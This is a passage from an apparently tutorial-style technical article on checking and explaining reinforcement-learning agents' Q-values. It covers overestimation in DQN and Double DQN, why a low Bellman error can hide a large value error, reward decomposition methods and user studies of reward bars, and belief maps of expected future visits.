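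In the last state, the higher estimate averages 0.5. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9, the targets average 0.45, and taking the maximum adds another 0.5, so the average rises to 0.95. One step before that, the average is about 1.36. Far from the end of the chain, it approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. With γ = 0.99, it approaches 50, even though every estimate is within 1 of its target. Real training averages out some of these errors over many updates, so 50 is an illustration, not a forecast for any game.

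In practice, the error also varies between states. A state with badly estimated actions is overestimated more, which makes the actions that lead there look better than they are. An agent may then head for a part of the game mainly because the network's estimates for it are poor.

### Separating the choice of an action from its value

In 2010, van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning to correct overestimation in Q-learning with tables. It keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with two worthless actions, the choice still favors whichever action has too high an estimate in the first set. But the second set's error for that action is equally likely to be +1 or −1 regardless of the choice, so the estimated value averages 0.

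Double DQN applies this to deep Q-learning without training a second network. The current network (θ) chooses the action, and the target network (θ⁻) supplies the value:

$$y^{\text{Double}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\,\theta^-\big)$$

Suppose the current network outputs 5 and 3 for two actions in the next state, and the target network outputs 2 and 4. DQN uses the target network's maximum, 4. Double DQN selects the first action, because it has the higher value in the current network, and uses the target network's value for it, 2. With the same two networks, the Double DQN target is never higher than the DQN target.

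Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from estimating its value, because the target network is an old copy of the current network and shares many of its errors. Right after each copy is made, the two networks are identical, and Double DQN is briefly the same as ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore updated the target network a third as often in a tuned version.

Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to its true values, and in Wizard of Wor and Asterix training was far more stable. Scores in the table are normalised so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The usual games started from the normal opening with a short random delay and lasted up to five minutes. The human starts were 100 positions per game from an expert's play, and each run lasted up to 30 minutes.

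| Score over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, usual starts | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Mean, usual starts | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Median, human starts | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Mean, human starts | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The means exaggerate some gains. The score in Double Dunk, a basketball game, rose from 17% to 397%, but only 3.1 points separated random play from the human tester, and the agent still lost by 6.3 points on average. On raw scores from the usual starts, Double DQN did better in 30 games, worse in 18 and the same in one. In Centipede, the score fell from 8,309 to 4,139.

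Van Hasselt's team concluded that overestimation caused the instability and the poorer policies. The evidence is good for Wizard of Wor and Asterix, where changing only the target eliminated both the inflated values and the collapses in score. But overestimation doesn't always lead to a poor policy, since DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating the values.

### What later work has revised

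Double DQN reduced the overestimation bias but did not eliminate it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) reran it on 57 Atari games in *Deep Double Q-learning*, using a modern optimiser and five seeds per game. It still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where both of the 2015 agents had scored nothing. The August 2026 tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that Double DQN leaves some estimation error and depends on the quality of its targets.

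Nagarajan and his co-authors returned to the 2010 idea and trained two Q-functions, each evaluating the actions the other chooses. In the main version, the two share all hidden layers and differ only in the output layer. Compared with Double DQN, this version overestimated less in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47. Its interquartile mean score, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 31% higher.

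More accurate values didn't always bring better play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the two functions entirely separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the agents often underestimated, but the gain in score over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each network its own replay memory lowered the estimates further and clearly hurt performance. A plausible reason is that networks that share less also learn less from each other's experience. A developer therefore can't treat a rising score as evidence that the printed Q-values have become more accurate, and an agent with accurate Q-values may still play poorly.

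### Why a low training loss is not enough

Testing predictions against returns takes extra runs of the game, while the training loss is already on the developer's screen. The loss, though, measures only the Bellman error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, worked out how loosely this is tied to the value error. Write Δ for the value error and ε for the Bellman error. For a fixed policy,

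$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

When the value errors of neighbouring states have the same sign, they partly cancel in the Bellman error. If every estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 100 − 99 = 1. A network whose estimates are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. At this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is consistent with any average value error between about 0.5 and 100. Overestimation gives most value errors the same sign, which is when the Bellman error understates them most.

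Plotting the loss on final steps separately partly solves this problem. At the final step of an episode, the target is just the reward, with no next estimate to cancel the error, so an error of 100 appears in full. Final steps are rare in a long game, so they have little effect on the average loss.

Fujimoto and colleagues also show that when a finite dataset lacks a step the policy would take, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on that dataset. Only the true values have zero error over every state and action. Suppose there is no reward anywhere, so every true value is 0, and the data contain a single step from state A to state B. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network that outputs 99 for A and 100 for B has a Bellman error of 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0 on the data, but its value for A is off by 99. The error at B goes undetected because the data include no step from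 B. Every replay memory of a large game has gaps like this.

To see whether such errors occur in practice, the team trained networks to predict the returns of fixed, skilled policies for five simulated robots. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, kept its targets fixed between updates, much as deep Q-learning does. On all 25 datasets from noisier versions of these policies, fitted Q-evaluation had the larger Bellman error but the smaller value error. On the noisiest data for a simulated humanoid, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and its predictions were off by 63% of the average true value, compared with 484 and 10% for fitted Q-evaluation.

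A developer who ranked these two networks by Bellman error would choose the wrong one, and the loss of fitted Q-evaluation was no better as a guide. But Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when Fujimoto and colleagues compared only networks trained by the same algorithm and tested them on states from the policy itself. The experiments used robots with continuous movements and a fixed policy, so the percentages are weak evidence about Atari, but the algebra applies to any Q-network evaluated on a fixed policy.

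### A check that a developer can run

The direct test needs the trained network and a simulator:

1. Freeze the weights and run the greedy policy from many different starting points.
2. At each step, record the state, the action, its Q-value and the reward.
3. After the episode, work backwards from the last step, computing each return as the reward plus γ times the return of the following step.
4. Subtract the return from the Q-value, and average over many visits.

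Here is an invented episode of four steps with γ = 0.9:

| Step | Q-value | Reward | Return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.63 | +0.77 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1 | 1.81 | +0.69 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.20 |

In a game with randomness, a single return can differ from a correct Q-value, so only a difference that persists over many runs is evidence of a value error. Nagarajan and colleagues measured overestimation in essentially this way, using completed episodes from evaluation phases during training. They compared each network's predictions with the returns of its own current policy, which also avoided the mismatch in the 2015 baseline.

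Several details can produce an apparent error where there is none, or hide a real one.

**Reward clipping.** A network trained on clipped rewards predicts the returns those rewards produce, so the developer has to clip the recorded rewards before calculating the real returns. Clipping also limits the possible returns, as the reward range did in Racetrack. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, any Q-value above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 must be wrong.

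Researchers often test agents with 5% random actions, which usually lowers the returns and makes correct Q-values look too high. Turning off the random actions fixes this, but in a deterministic game every episode from the same start is then identical. Using different starting points restores some variety, as the 2015 study did with random delays and positions taken from human play.

If the developer stops the game after five minutes, the measured returns omit rewards the agent would have collected later. With γ = 0.99 and a steady flow of rewards, the measured return for a state 50 steps before the cut-off is only about 40% of the true return. Excluding states in the last 500 steps of any interrupted episode from the comparison reduces the missing share to less than 1%. Returns should also end at the same events that ended episodes in training. If training treated a lost life as the end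 of an episode, the Q-values don't include rewards from the next life.

### Testing the actions the agent rejects

The steps so far test only the Q-values of actions the agent takes. If the network wrongly outputs a low value for the best action, the agent never tries it, and every recorded prediction may still be accurate. To test the other Q-values, the developer can save the simulator's state, force a different action once, let the greedy policy take over again and compare the return with that action's Q-value. In Pong, the developer would force "down" at the moment when the network's output for it was −0.9 and record the return that followed.

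Forced actions also separate harmless errors from harmful ones. Here are two faulty networks for the four-cell corridor, where the true values are −5 for left and 9 for right:

| | Q(left) | Q(right) | Error, left | Error, right | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 15 | 29 | +20 | +20 | right |
| Network B | 12 | 9 | +17 | 0 | left |

Network A plays perfectly despite having the larger average error. Network B sends the agent into the pit, even though its Q-value for going right is exact. The choice changes when the errors of two actions differ by more than their true values do, which here means by more than 14. The average overestimation that researchers report for a game doesn't show this difference, because it covers only the actions the agent took. A developer should therefore compare errors between actions in the same state, and treat a uniform error mainly as a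 reason not to quote Q-values as score forecasts.

The same runs can expose a faulty reward. The developer can add up both the clipped and the original rewards in each run. If a forced action gets a lower clipped total but a higher original total than another action, clipping has changed which of the two is better.

Forcing an action requires a simulator that can return to a saved state, which no physical robot can do, and forcing a bad action on a real machine may be dangerous. Small differences in value, such as the average action gap of 0.04 in Seaquest, also take many runs to confirm. If returns from a state varied with a standard deviation of 2, the developer would need about 20,000 runs of each action to estimate such a gap with a standard error of 0.02. It makes sense to start with states where the network's ranking looks odd or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

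Developers should check rarely visited states separately, because the average error weights each state by how often the agent reaches it. An error of 50 in a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps adds only 0.005 to the average. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel out, so developers should look at the spread and the largest errors, grouped by situation, as well as the mean. If the agent almost never reaches a situation by itself, developers can only get a return by starting episodes there, using states taken from human play or built by hand.

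## Splitting Q-values by type of reward

A developer can check whether a Q-value is right by forcing actions in a simulator, but this doesn't show which rewards make up the value. A driving agent's Q-value of 2 could mean slow, safe progress or fast progress with a serious risk of a crash. Most reward functions have named parts, such as a bonus for progress and a penalty for collisions, which the training code adds together before the agent learns from them. Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate. For each action, the network outputs one Q-value per part, and the agent chooses between actions by the sum of these values.

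*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) split rewards this way to build one agent out of several simpler learners. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used the same idea to explain agents' decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) worked out how to train the components so that developers can trust explanations based on them.

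### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward is a sum of components, R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a). The component Q-value is the expected return from component c alone:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The ordinary Q-value is then the sum of the component Q-values:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_c \sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

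The first step replaces the reward with the sum of its components. The second adds the same numbers in a different order. The third uses the fact that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, which holds even when the components depend on each other, as speed and collisions do. Every term must use the same policy π and the same discount factor.

In the four-cell corridor, the reward components are the goal and the pit. Going right has a goal value of 9 and a pit value of 0, and going left has a goal value of 0 and a pit value of −5.

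If rewards are clipped to [−1, 1], the clipped components may not add up to the clipped total. For example, if one step brings +6 for progress and −4 for a collision, the total of 2 is clipped to 1, but the separately clipped components add up to 1 − 1 = 0. A developer who clips the components separately therefore trains the agent on a different reward from the clipped total.

### One policy for every component

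The proof holds for any fixed policy, but the policy changes during training, and the obvious way to train the components gives wrong estimates. Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), a 2017 method, gives each component its own Q-learning target, r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′). Each component's estimate then assumes that, from the next step on, the agent will act only to maximize that component's reward.

Suppose an agent stands between a gold bar worth 10 on its left and a treasure worth 15 on its right. Taking either one ends the episode, and the agent can also wait. With γ = 0.99 and perfect training, HRA produces these values:

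| Action | Gold | Treasure | HRA's sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait | 9.9 | 14.85 | 24.75 | 14.85 |

The gold estimate for waiting assumes that the agent will go left next, and the treasure estimate assumes that it will go right, but it can't do both. The agent waits, gets the same estimates at the next step, and so waits forever.

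Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept pushing against a wall until the episode ran out. The component values showed that it did this because the gold component predicted gold for every action that kept the episode going, but the agent never collected that gold.

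Their remedy, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), first finds the action with the highest total in the next state, and then uses that action in every component's target:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad y_c = r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+)$$

In the example, a⁺ is "right", so the targets for waiting are 0 for gold and 14.85 for treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, both the total and each component converge to the correct values for the optimal policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In Cliffworld, the component errors fell almost to zero with the network version of drQ and stayed large with HRA, but those networks were linear and had a separate input for each cell, so they were little different from a table.

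Another solution is to use the action the agent actually takes next, as the algorithm Sarsa does. Russell and Zimdars showed that this leads to a globally optimal policy, while separate Q-learning for each component doesn't. The drawback for explanation is that the component values include the consequences of random actions the agent takes during training. If the developer later switches exploration off, the values still reflect those random actions, even though the agent no longer takes them.

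Component values can also be less stable than their total. Suppose two later routes are equally good, one with +6 for progress and −3.5 for collisions, the other with +3 and −0.5. If a training update switches the agent from the first to the second, the total remains 2.5 but the collision value jumps from −3.5 to −0.5. Single updates often change greedy actions, so a developer should compare several saved copies of the agent rather than rely on one set of bars.

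### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Here is a choice between two actions in an invented driving task:

| | Progress | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| Action B | +3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| B minus A | −3 | +3.5 | +0.5 |

The agent picks action B, which scores 3 lower on progress but 3.5 higher on collision avoidance. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart.

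If the penalty for a collision is 100 and a collision ends the episode, a collision value of −4 for action A means that the discounted chance of a collision is 4%. Discounting makes later collisions count for less, so the actual chance is at least 4% if the estimate is right. If the collision would come ten steps later and γ is 0.9, the chance is about 11%.

The bar chart is harder to read with ten components. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) picks out the few components that determine which action is preferred. The preferred action's advantage in component c is Δ_c, and the total size of its disadvantages is d. The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive Δ_c values that add up to more than d. In the example, d = 3, so the collision advantage of 3.5 is enough by itself.

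The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. If v is the sum of all the advantages in MSX⁺ except the smallest, then MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. Here MSX⁺ has only one reason, so v = 0, and the progress disadvantage of 3 exceeds it. The full explanation is that the agent prefers B because of collisions, despite losing progress.

Suppose there are four components, and B's advantages over A are 2.5 for collisions and 0.8 for comfort, while its disadvantages are 3 for progress and 0.2 for fuel. The disadvantages total d = 3.2, so the collision advantage alone is not enough. Adding comfort gives 3.3, so MSX⁺ contains both. Without comfort, the total is v = 2.5, and the progress disadvantage alone exceeds that, so the explanation leaves out fuel.

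Juozapaitis and colleagues intend both sets to be empty when one action is better on every component. But their printed formula would still select one advantage, because the total must be strictly greater than zero.

An MSX depends on how the developer has divided the reward. If the collision penalty in the first example were split into separate penalties for cars and walls, with an advantage of 1.75 for each, MSX⁺ would need both. An MSX also explains only the ranking of two actions, so a developer who believes that neither action should be possible in that state needs another kind of explanation.

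### How developers used the components

Juozapaitis and colleagues built their interface for reinforcement learning practitioners and tested it by inspecting their own agents. In one task, Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The reward includes a bonus for landing and penalties for crashing and using fuel. To guide learning, the environment's designers also added shaping rewards for things like moving slowly and getting closer to the pad.

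The drQ agent landed safely, but the shaping rewards drove almost all of its decisions. Even near the ground, where a crash was the obvious danger, the MSX consisted of the rewards for velocity and distance to the pad. The agent's behaviour wasn't wrong, but it may be relying on shaping rewards that don't always agree with the real objective.

They found a more serious error in HRA's estimates, where some components that could only bring penalties had very large positive values. They traced these to the optimiser, Adam, which could push the estimates slightly above zero early in training. The targets then fed the error back into later updates and amplified it. A developer looking only at total Q-values could easily miss this, because a positive total may be reasonable.

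The most detailed account of redesigning agents is *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022), from Sony AI and the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers used component values to find and repair three problems. Their algorithm, SAC-D, is an actor-critic method, not Q-learning. One network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and another, the actor, chooses the action. This suits continuous actions such as engine thrust, where the agent can't compare every option. Because the critic's components all describe the actor's policy, they mean the same as the component Q-values above.

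In a continuous version of Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the predictions for each reward component against the returns the agent actually received. Most matched well, but the landing prediction stayed flat at the end of the episode while the actual return kept rising. They found that the simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and that the agent's inputs don't change during this time. Because the inputs lacked information about how far away the reward was, the network had to output the same value whether it was 30 steps away or one.

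They added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving, and trained new value networks with and without it on 2,000 flights. Over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the input reduced the typical prediction error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual return from 0.52 to 0.996. They measured only the predictions here, so the result doesn't show that the extra input makes the agent land better.

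The true value of the crash component can never be positive, but the agent's estimates of it drifted above zero once the agent had learned to land. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training targets at zero and added a loss that penalized positive outputs. The estimates then stayed negative, but the agent's performance didn't change. The fault was clearest with a replay memory of 20,000 transitions instead of the usual million, and they used the smaller memory for their demonstration.

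In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles without falling. Early in training, the robot often stood still. Its predicted value for forward progress was close to zero, and the penalty for falling had the most effect on its actions. Because the penalty discouraged exploration, MacGlashan and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 at first and raised the weight to 1 during training. Over ten runs, these robots made significantly more progress in the first 200,000 updates than robots trained with the full penalty from the start.

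To measure a component's effect on an action, they compare the slope of the total Q-value with its slope when component i is left out:

$$I_i = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\rVert$$

where λ is a step size. They call the result influence. The two Q-functions differ only by component i multiplied by its weight, so influence is simply how steeply that weighted component changes around the chosen action. A component that adds 50 to every action has no influence, however tall its bar. Averaged over training, influence in Lunar Lander was high for the shaping rewards on position, angle and velocity, which agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues found using a different algorithm.

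A Q-network with a fixed list of actions has no such slope. The simplest substitute is to remove a component and see whether the greedy action changes. In the driving example, removing collisions changes the choice to A, which then has a value of 6 to B's 3. Removing progress leaves B ahead, at −0.5 to A's −4. This test shows only the effect on the current decision. An agent retrained without a collision penalty would also drive differently after that decision, so all its other component values would change.

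Learning more outputs made training harder. A simple version of SAC-D scored worse than the standard algorithm across eight tasks. The standard algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to limit overestimation. One reason for the worse scores was that the simple version took the lower value of each component separately, which can make the total too low. If one critic outputs 6 and −4 and the other outputs 5 and −2, their totals are 2 and 3, but the lower values add up to 5 − 4 = 1, which is below both. Using all the components from the critic with the lower total fixed this.

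A further correction for conflicting updates raised the average score to the standard algorithm's level, but slowed training on the walking task from 174 steps per second to 26. Without that correction, SAC-D ran at 142 steps per second but did badly on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Episodes there rarely ended in failure, so the network had few examples of suddenly losing all future rewards to learn from. The errors were large in the separate components, but may have partly cancelled out in an ordinary Q-value.

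These cases are good evidence that component values can lead a developer to a specific repair, but weaker evidence that the method saves time. MacGlashan and colleagues chose well-studied tasks that their agents could eventually learn without these repairs, and they didn't compare developers who had component values with developers who didn't.

### What people without AI training learned

The controlled studies of reward bars recruited few, if any, developers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Their 124 participants at Oregon State University watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The reward had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

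One group of participants saw only the game, a second also saw reward bars, a third also saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw the game with both. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither. Across all groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was less clear (p = 0.086). Prediction accuracy showed no such pattern. It varied greatly from one decision to the next and didn't improve over the session. In three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Having both explanations also added more time than the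 sum of what each added alone.

The reward bars exposed one fault. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues found the cause in the training algorithm, a form of Sarsa. While exploring, the agent sometimes attacked friendly forts at random, and its values included that damage. Once training and exploration ended, it attacked friends only if it had no other choice. The values were therefore reasonable for the exploring agent but wrong for the one the participants were watching. Eight people is a small share of those who saw the bars, but the result shows that people without AI training can use them to spot a real fault.

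Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) studied another combination in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, testing whether the bars work better on the states that HIGHLIGHTS picks out as important. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and analysed answers from 127 people for a highway-driving task and 159 for Ms. Pacman. Participants saw either states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states sampled at random from the agent's play, with or without reward bars. They then had to work out what each agent valued more, such as speed or changing lanes.

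The bars improved accuracy in both tasks, while HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Ms. Pacman. Combining the two was not significantly better than showing bars on randomly sampled states in either task, though it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a driver that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, an average of 55% of answers were correct with the combination and 44% with the bars alone, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

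Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well. Asking which reward an agent prefers is close to asking which bar is taller. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the bars, because the groups without them watched short videos while the others saw still images. The agents used HRA, in which each component's estimate assumes that the agent will later take the best actions for that component alone. The bars are faithful to the agent's computation, since they add up to the numbers that determined its choices, but they may be wrong as forecasts of the rewards it will collect.

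*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* found a clearer benefit from combining explanations. Its authors, Amitai, Septon and Amir, showed people a video of what happened after the agent's chosen action next to what would have happened after its second choice. The two studies, again with Mechanical Turk workers who mostly rated their knowledge of AI as low, produced these average scores for identifying the agents' preferences:

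| Participants | Summary only | Outcome videos | Reward bars | Videos and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115, one explanation type each | 31% | 42% | 45% | 64% |
| 49, all three explanation types | – | 40% | 48% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone, while the difference between videos and bars was not significant. Part of the gain may have come from the bars, because the combined display showed them for both actions, whereas the bars-only display appears to have shown them only for the chosen one. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, even though they answered more accurately with it.

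Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four explanation methods in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained deep Q-network agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Participants were recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and needed only a secondary-school qualification. Each answered four questions per method, and guessing would get 25% right on average.

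| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The explanation of expected rewards divides the Q-value by time, not by reward type, so this study doesn't test reward bars. But the results show that people may learn little from reward predictions without labels. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and did little better than chance on the other three goals. Only that agent received negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign alone. Labelled bars would make this test much easier, but they would also nearly reveal the answer.

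Participants were often confident when they were wrong. About 24% of high-confidence answers about saliency maps were correct. For the written descriptions, accuracy fell to 21% when people felt very confident. Accuracy didn't correlate with how easy people found an explanation or how well they thought they understood it. Towers and colleagues did not test any repairs, and they did not select participants for experience with training agents, so the study doesn't show how well a developer who knows the reward function would do.

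### Checking the bars and the reward behind them

Reward decomposition is still in use. A June 2026 survey, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, includes drQ among its methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents. A newer approach uses a language model to split the reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a model the code of a reward function and asks it to return a version that outputs each component separately, with a short name for each. A developer can check the arithmetic by running both versions on recorded steps and confirming that the components add up to the original reward. This check won't catch a misleading name, such as "safety" for a component that measures only distance to the car ahead.

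The estimate for each component needs its own check, because errors in different components can cancel out. Suppose action A's true values are +3 for progress and −1 for collisions, while the network outputs +6 and −4. The total of 2 is correct, so comparing total Q-values with returns would not reveal that both component estimates are off by 3. To catch such errors, developers can record each reward component during the test runs and calculate a separate return for each, much as MacGlashan and colleagues did when they found the landing problem.

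Estimating the average of a rare penalty takes many runs. If the penalty for a collision is 100 and collisions happen in 4% of runs, the average penalty is 4 per run, but individual runs vary so much that estimating this average with a standard error of 1 would take nearly 400 runs.

A hazard left out of the reward has no bar. If a driving reward has no term for cyclists, the agent may pass ten centimetres from them, and its progress and collision bars will look the same as on an empty road until it hits one. Even then, the collision bar changes only if the collision penalty covers cyclists.

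The highway studies had a milder version of this problem. The agents lost 3 points for a crash, but the display had bars only for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. A crash ended the episode, so an action that avoided one could have taller bars for these three rewards, because the agent would have longer to collect them. Someone looking at the bars could easily conclude that the agent was changing lanes to earn the reward for doing so, when it was actually avoiding a crash.

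A developer who suspects that the reward omits a hazard can add a component for it with a weight of zero. The network would then learn to predict, for example, how often the agent will pass within a metre of a cyclist, but this prediction would not affect the agent's choice of action. If the number is high, the developer knows that the reward needs a new penalty. This works only for hazards that the developer has thought of and that occur in the training data.

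## Recovering which future events a Q-value stands for

The same Q-value can stand for different futures. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 now gives a Q-value of 9, and so does a reward of 10 one step later. If both rewards are for progress, splitting the Q-value by type of reward doesn't separate these cases. To know where the agent is heading, a developer needs to know which states it is likely to visit or when its rewards are likely to arrive. Researchers have trained Q-learning agents to predict both.

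### Why the number alone can't identify the future

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) present a theorem that if a task has more than one optimal policy, no method applied after training can determine from the Q-values which future events they stand for.

The proof is a counterexample without discounting or randomness. An agent starts in state s₀ and moves up to s₁ or down to s₂, with no reward for either move. In s₁, moving up ends the episode with a reward of 2 and moving down ends it with 1. In s₂, these rewards are swapped. Both first moves are therefore worth 2. The value of s₀ is 2 whether the agent goes up twice or down twice, so it doesn't indicate which route the agent will take. This rules out, for example, predicting an agent's route from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

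The example proves less than the wording of the theorem suggests. A developer who has the Q-values of every state and knows where each action leads can trace both routes by hand. In a larger task, the developer can run the agent in a simulator and watch where it goes. But neither approach recovers the experience that produced the estimate. A move may have a low Q-value because it ended badly in the few episodes the agent learned from, even if it rarely ends badly in the simulator. To recover the futures that went into the estimate, Yau and colleagues record them during training.

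### Recording expected visits in a belief map

Suppose the reward R depends only on the state and the action. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, we can group them by the state-action pair x that produced them:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t,a_t)\big] = \sum_x R(x) \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t\, P\big((s_t,a_t)=x\big)}_{H(s,a)[x]}$$

The inner sum is the expected number of visits to x, with later visits discounted. Yau and colleagues call the full set of these numbers the belief map, H(s, a). In the four-cell corridor, the map for going right from the starting cell has a 1 for "right in the starting cell" and a 0.9 for "right in the empty cell". Multiplying these by their rewards of 0 and 10 and adding the results gives the Q-value of 9.

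Visits to a pair accumulate in the same way as rewards, as if each visit brought a reward of 1. The agent can therefore learn them with the ordinary Q-learning update, replacing the reward with a map that has a 1 at the current pair and zeros everywhere else:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a^+) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^+) - H(s,a)\big]$$

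Here α is the learning rate and a⁺ is the greedy action in the next state. As with reward components, both updates must use the same a⁺.

Yau and colleagues prove that the map always adds up to the Q-value if both start at zero. At the start, both sides are zero. Suppose they match before some update. Multiplying the new map by the rewards gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a^+)\big]$$

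which is the new Q-value, so they still match afterwards.

The match holds even while the estimates are wrong. Suppose the corridor agent learns with α = 0.5 and has walked to the goal once, which raised Q(right) in the empty cell to 5. When it steps right from the starting cell on its second trip, Q(right) in the starting cell rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The map's entry for "right in the empty cell" is now 0.225, and multiplying it by the reward of 10 also gives 2.25. The correct Q-value is 9, and the correct map entry is 0.9. Because the map matches the agent's current estimate, it can help a developer find out why that estimate is poor.

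### What the maps showed

The researchers tested belief maps on three small tasks. In a simplified blackjack game, they compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored experience. The poorer agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its map put more weight on going bust after another card than the good agent's map did. Watching it play would have revealed the early stopping but not the exaggerated risk behind it. Because the researchers created the fault themselves, the example shows how a belief map can explain a known weakness but doesn't show that developers would find an unknown one.

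In Taxi, a car on a small grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in an episode, the map showed several possible routes overlaid on one another, including the outward and return journeys. As the car drove on, the map came to show only a single shortest path.

To compare two actions, Yau and colleagues scaled the actions' maps to the same range and subtracted one from the other. In one state, the maps for the best and second-best actions traced two different routes that were equally good. The Q-values could not have shown this difference, so this state is a real example of the ambiguity in the theorem.

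In another state, the second-best action would have left the car in place, as a move into a wall would. If the car then took the best action, the map for hitting the wall would be one visit to the current state plus γ times the map for the best action. This would show a developer that the lower Q-value came from a delay rather than a worse route. Unlike the Racetrack agents whose greedy action was to stand still, a greedy agent here would never choose the action that left it in place, so the fault wouldn't affect it.

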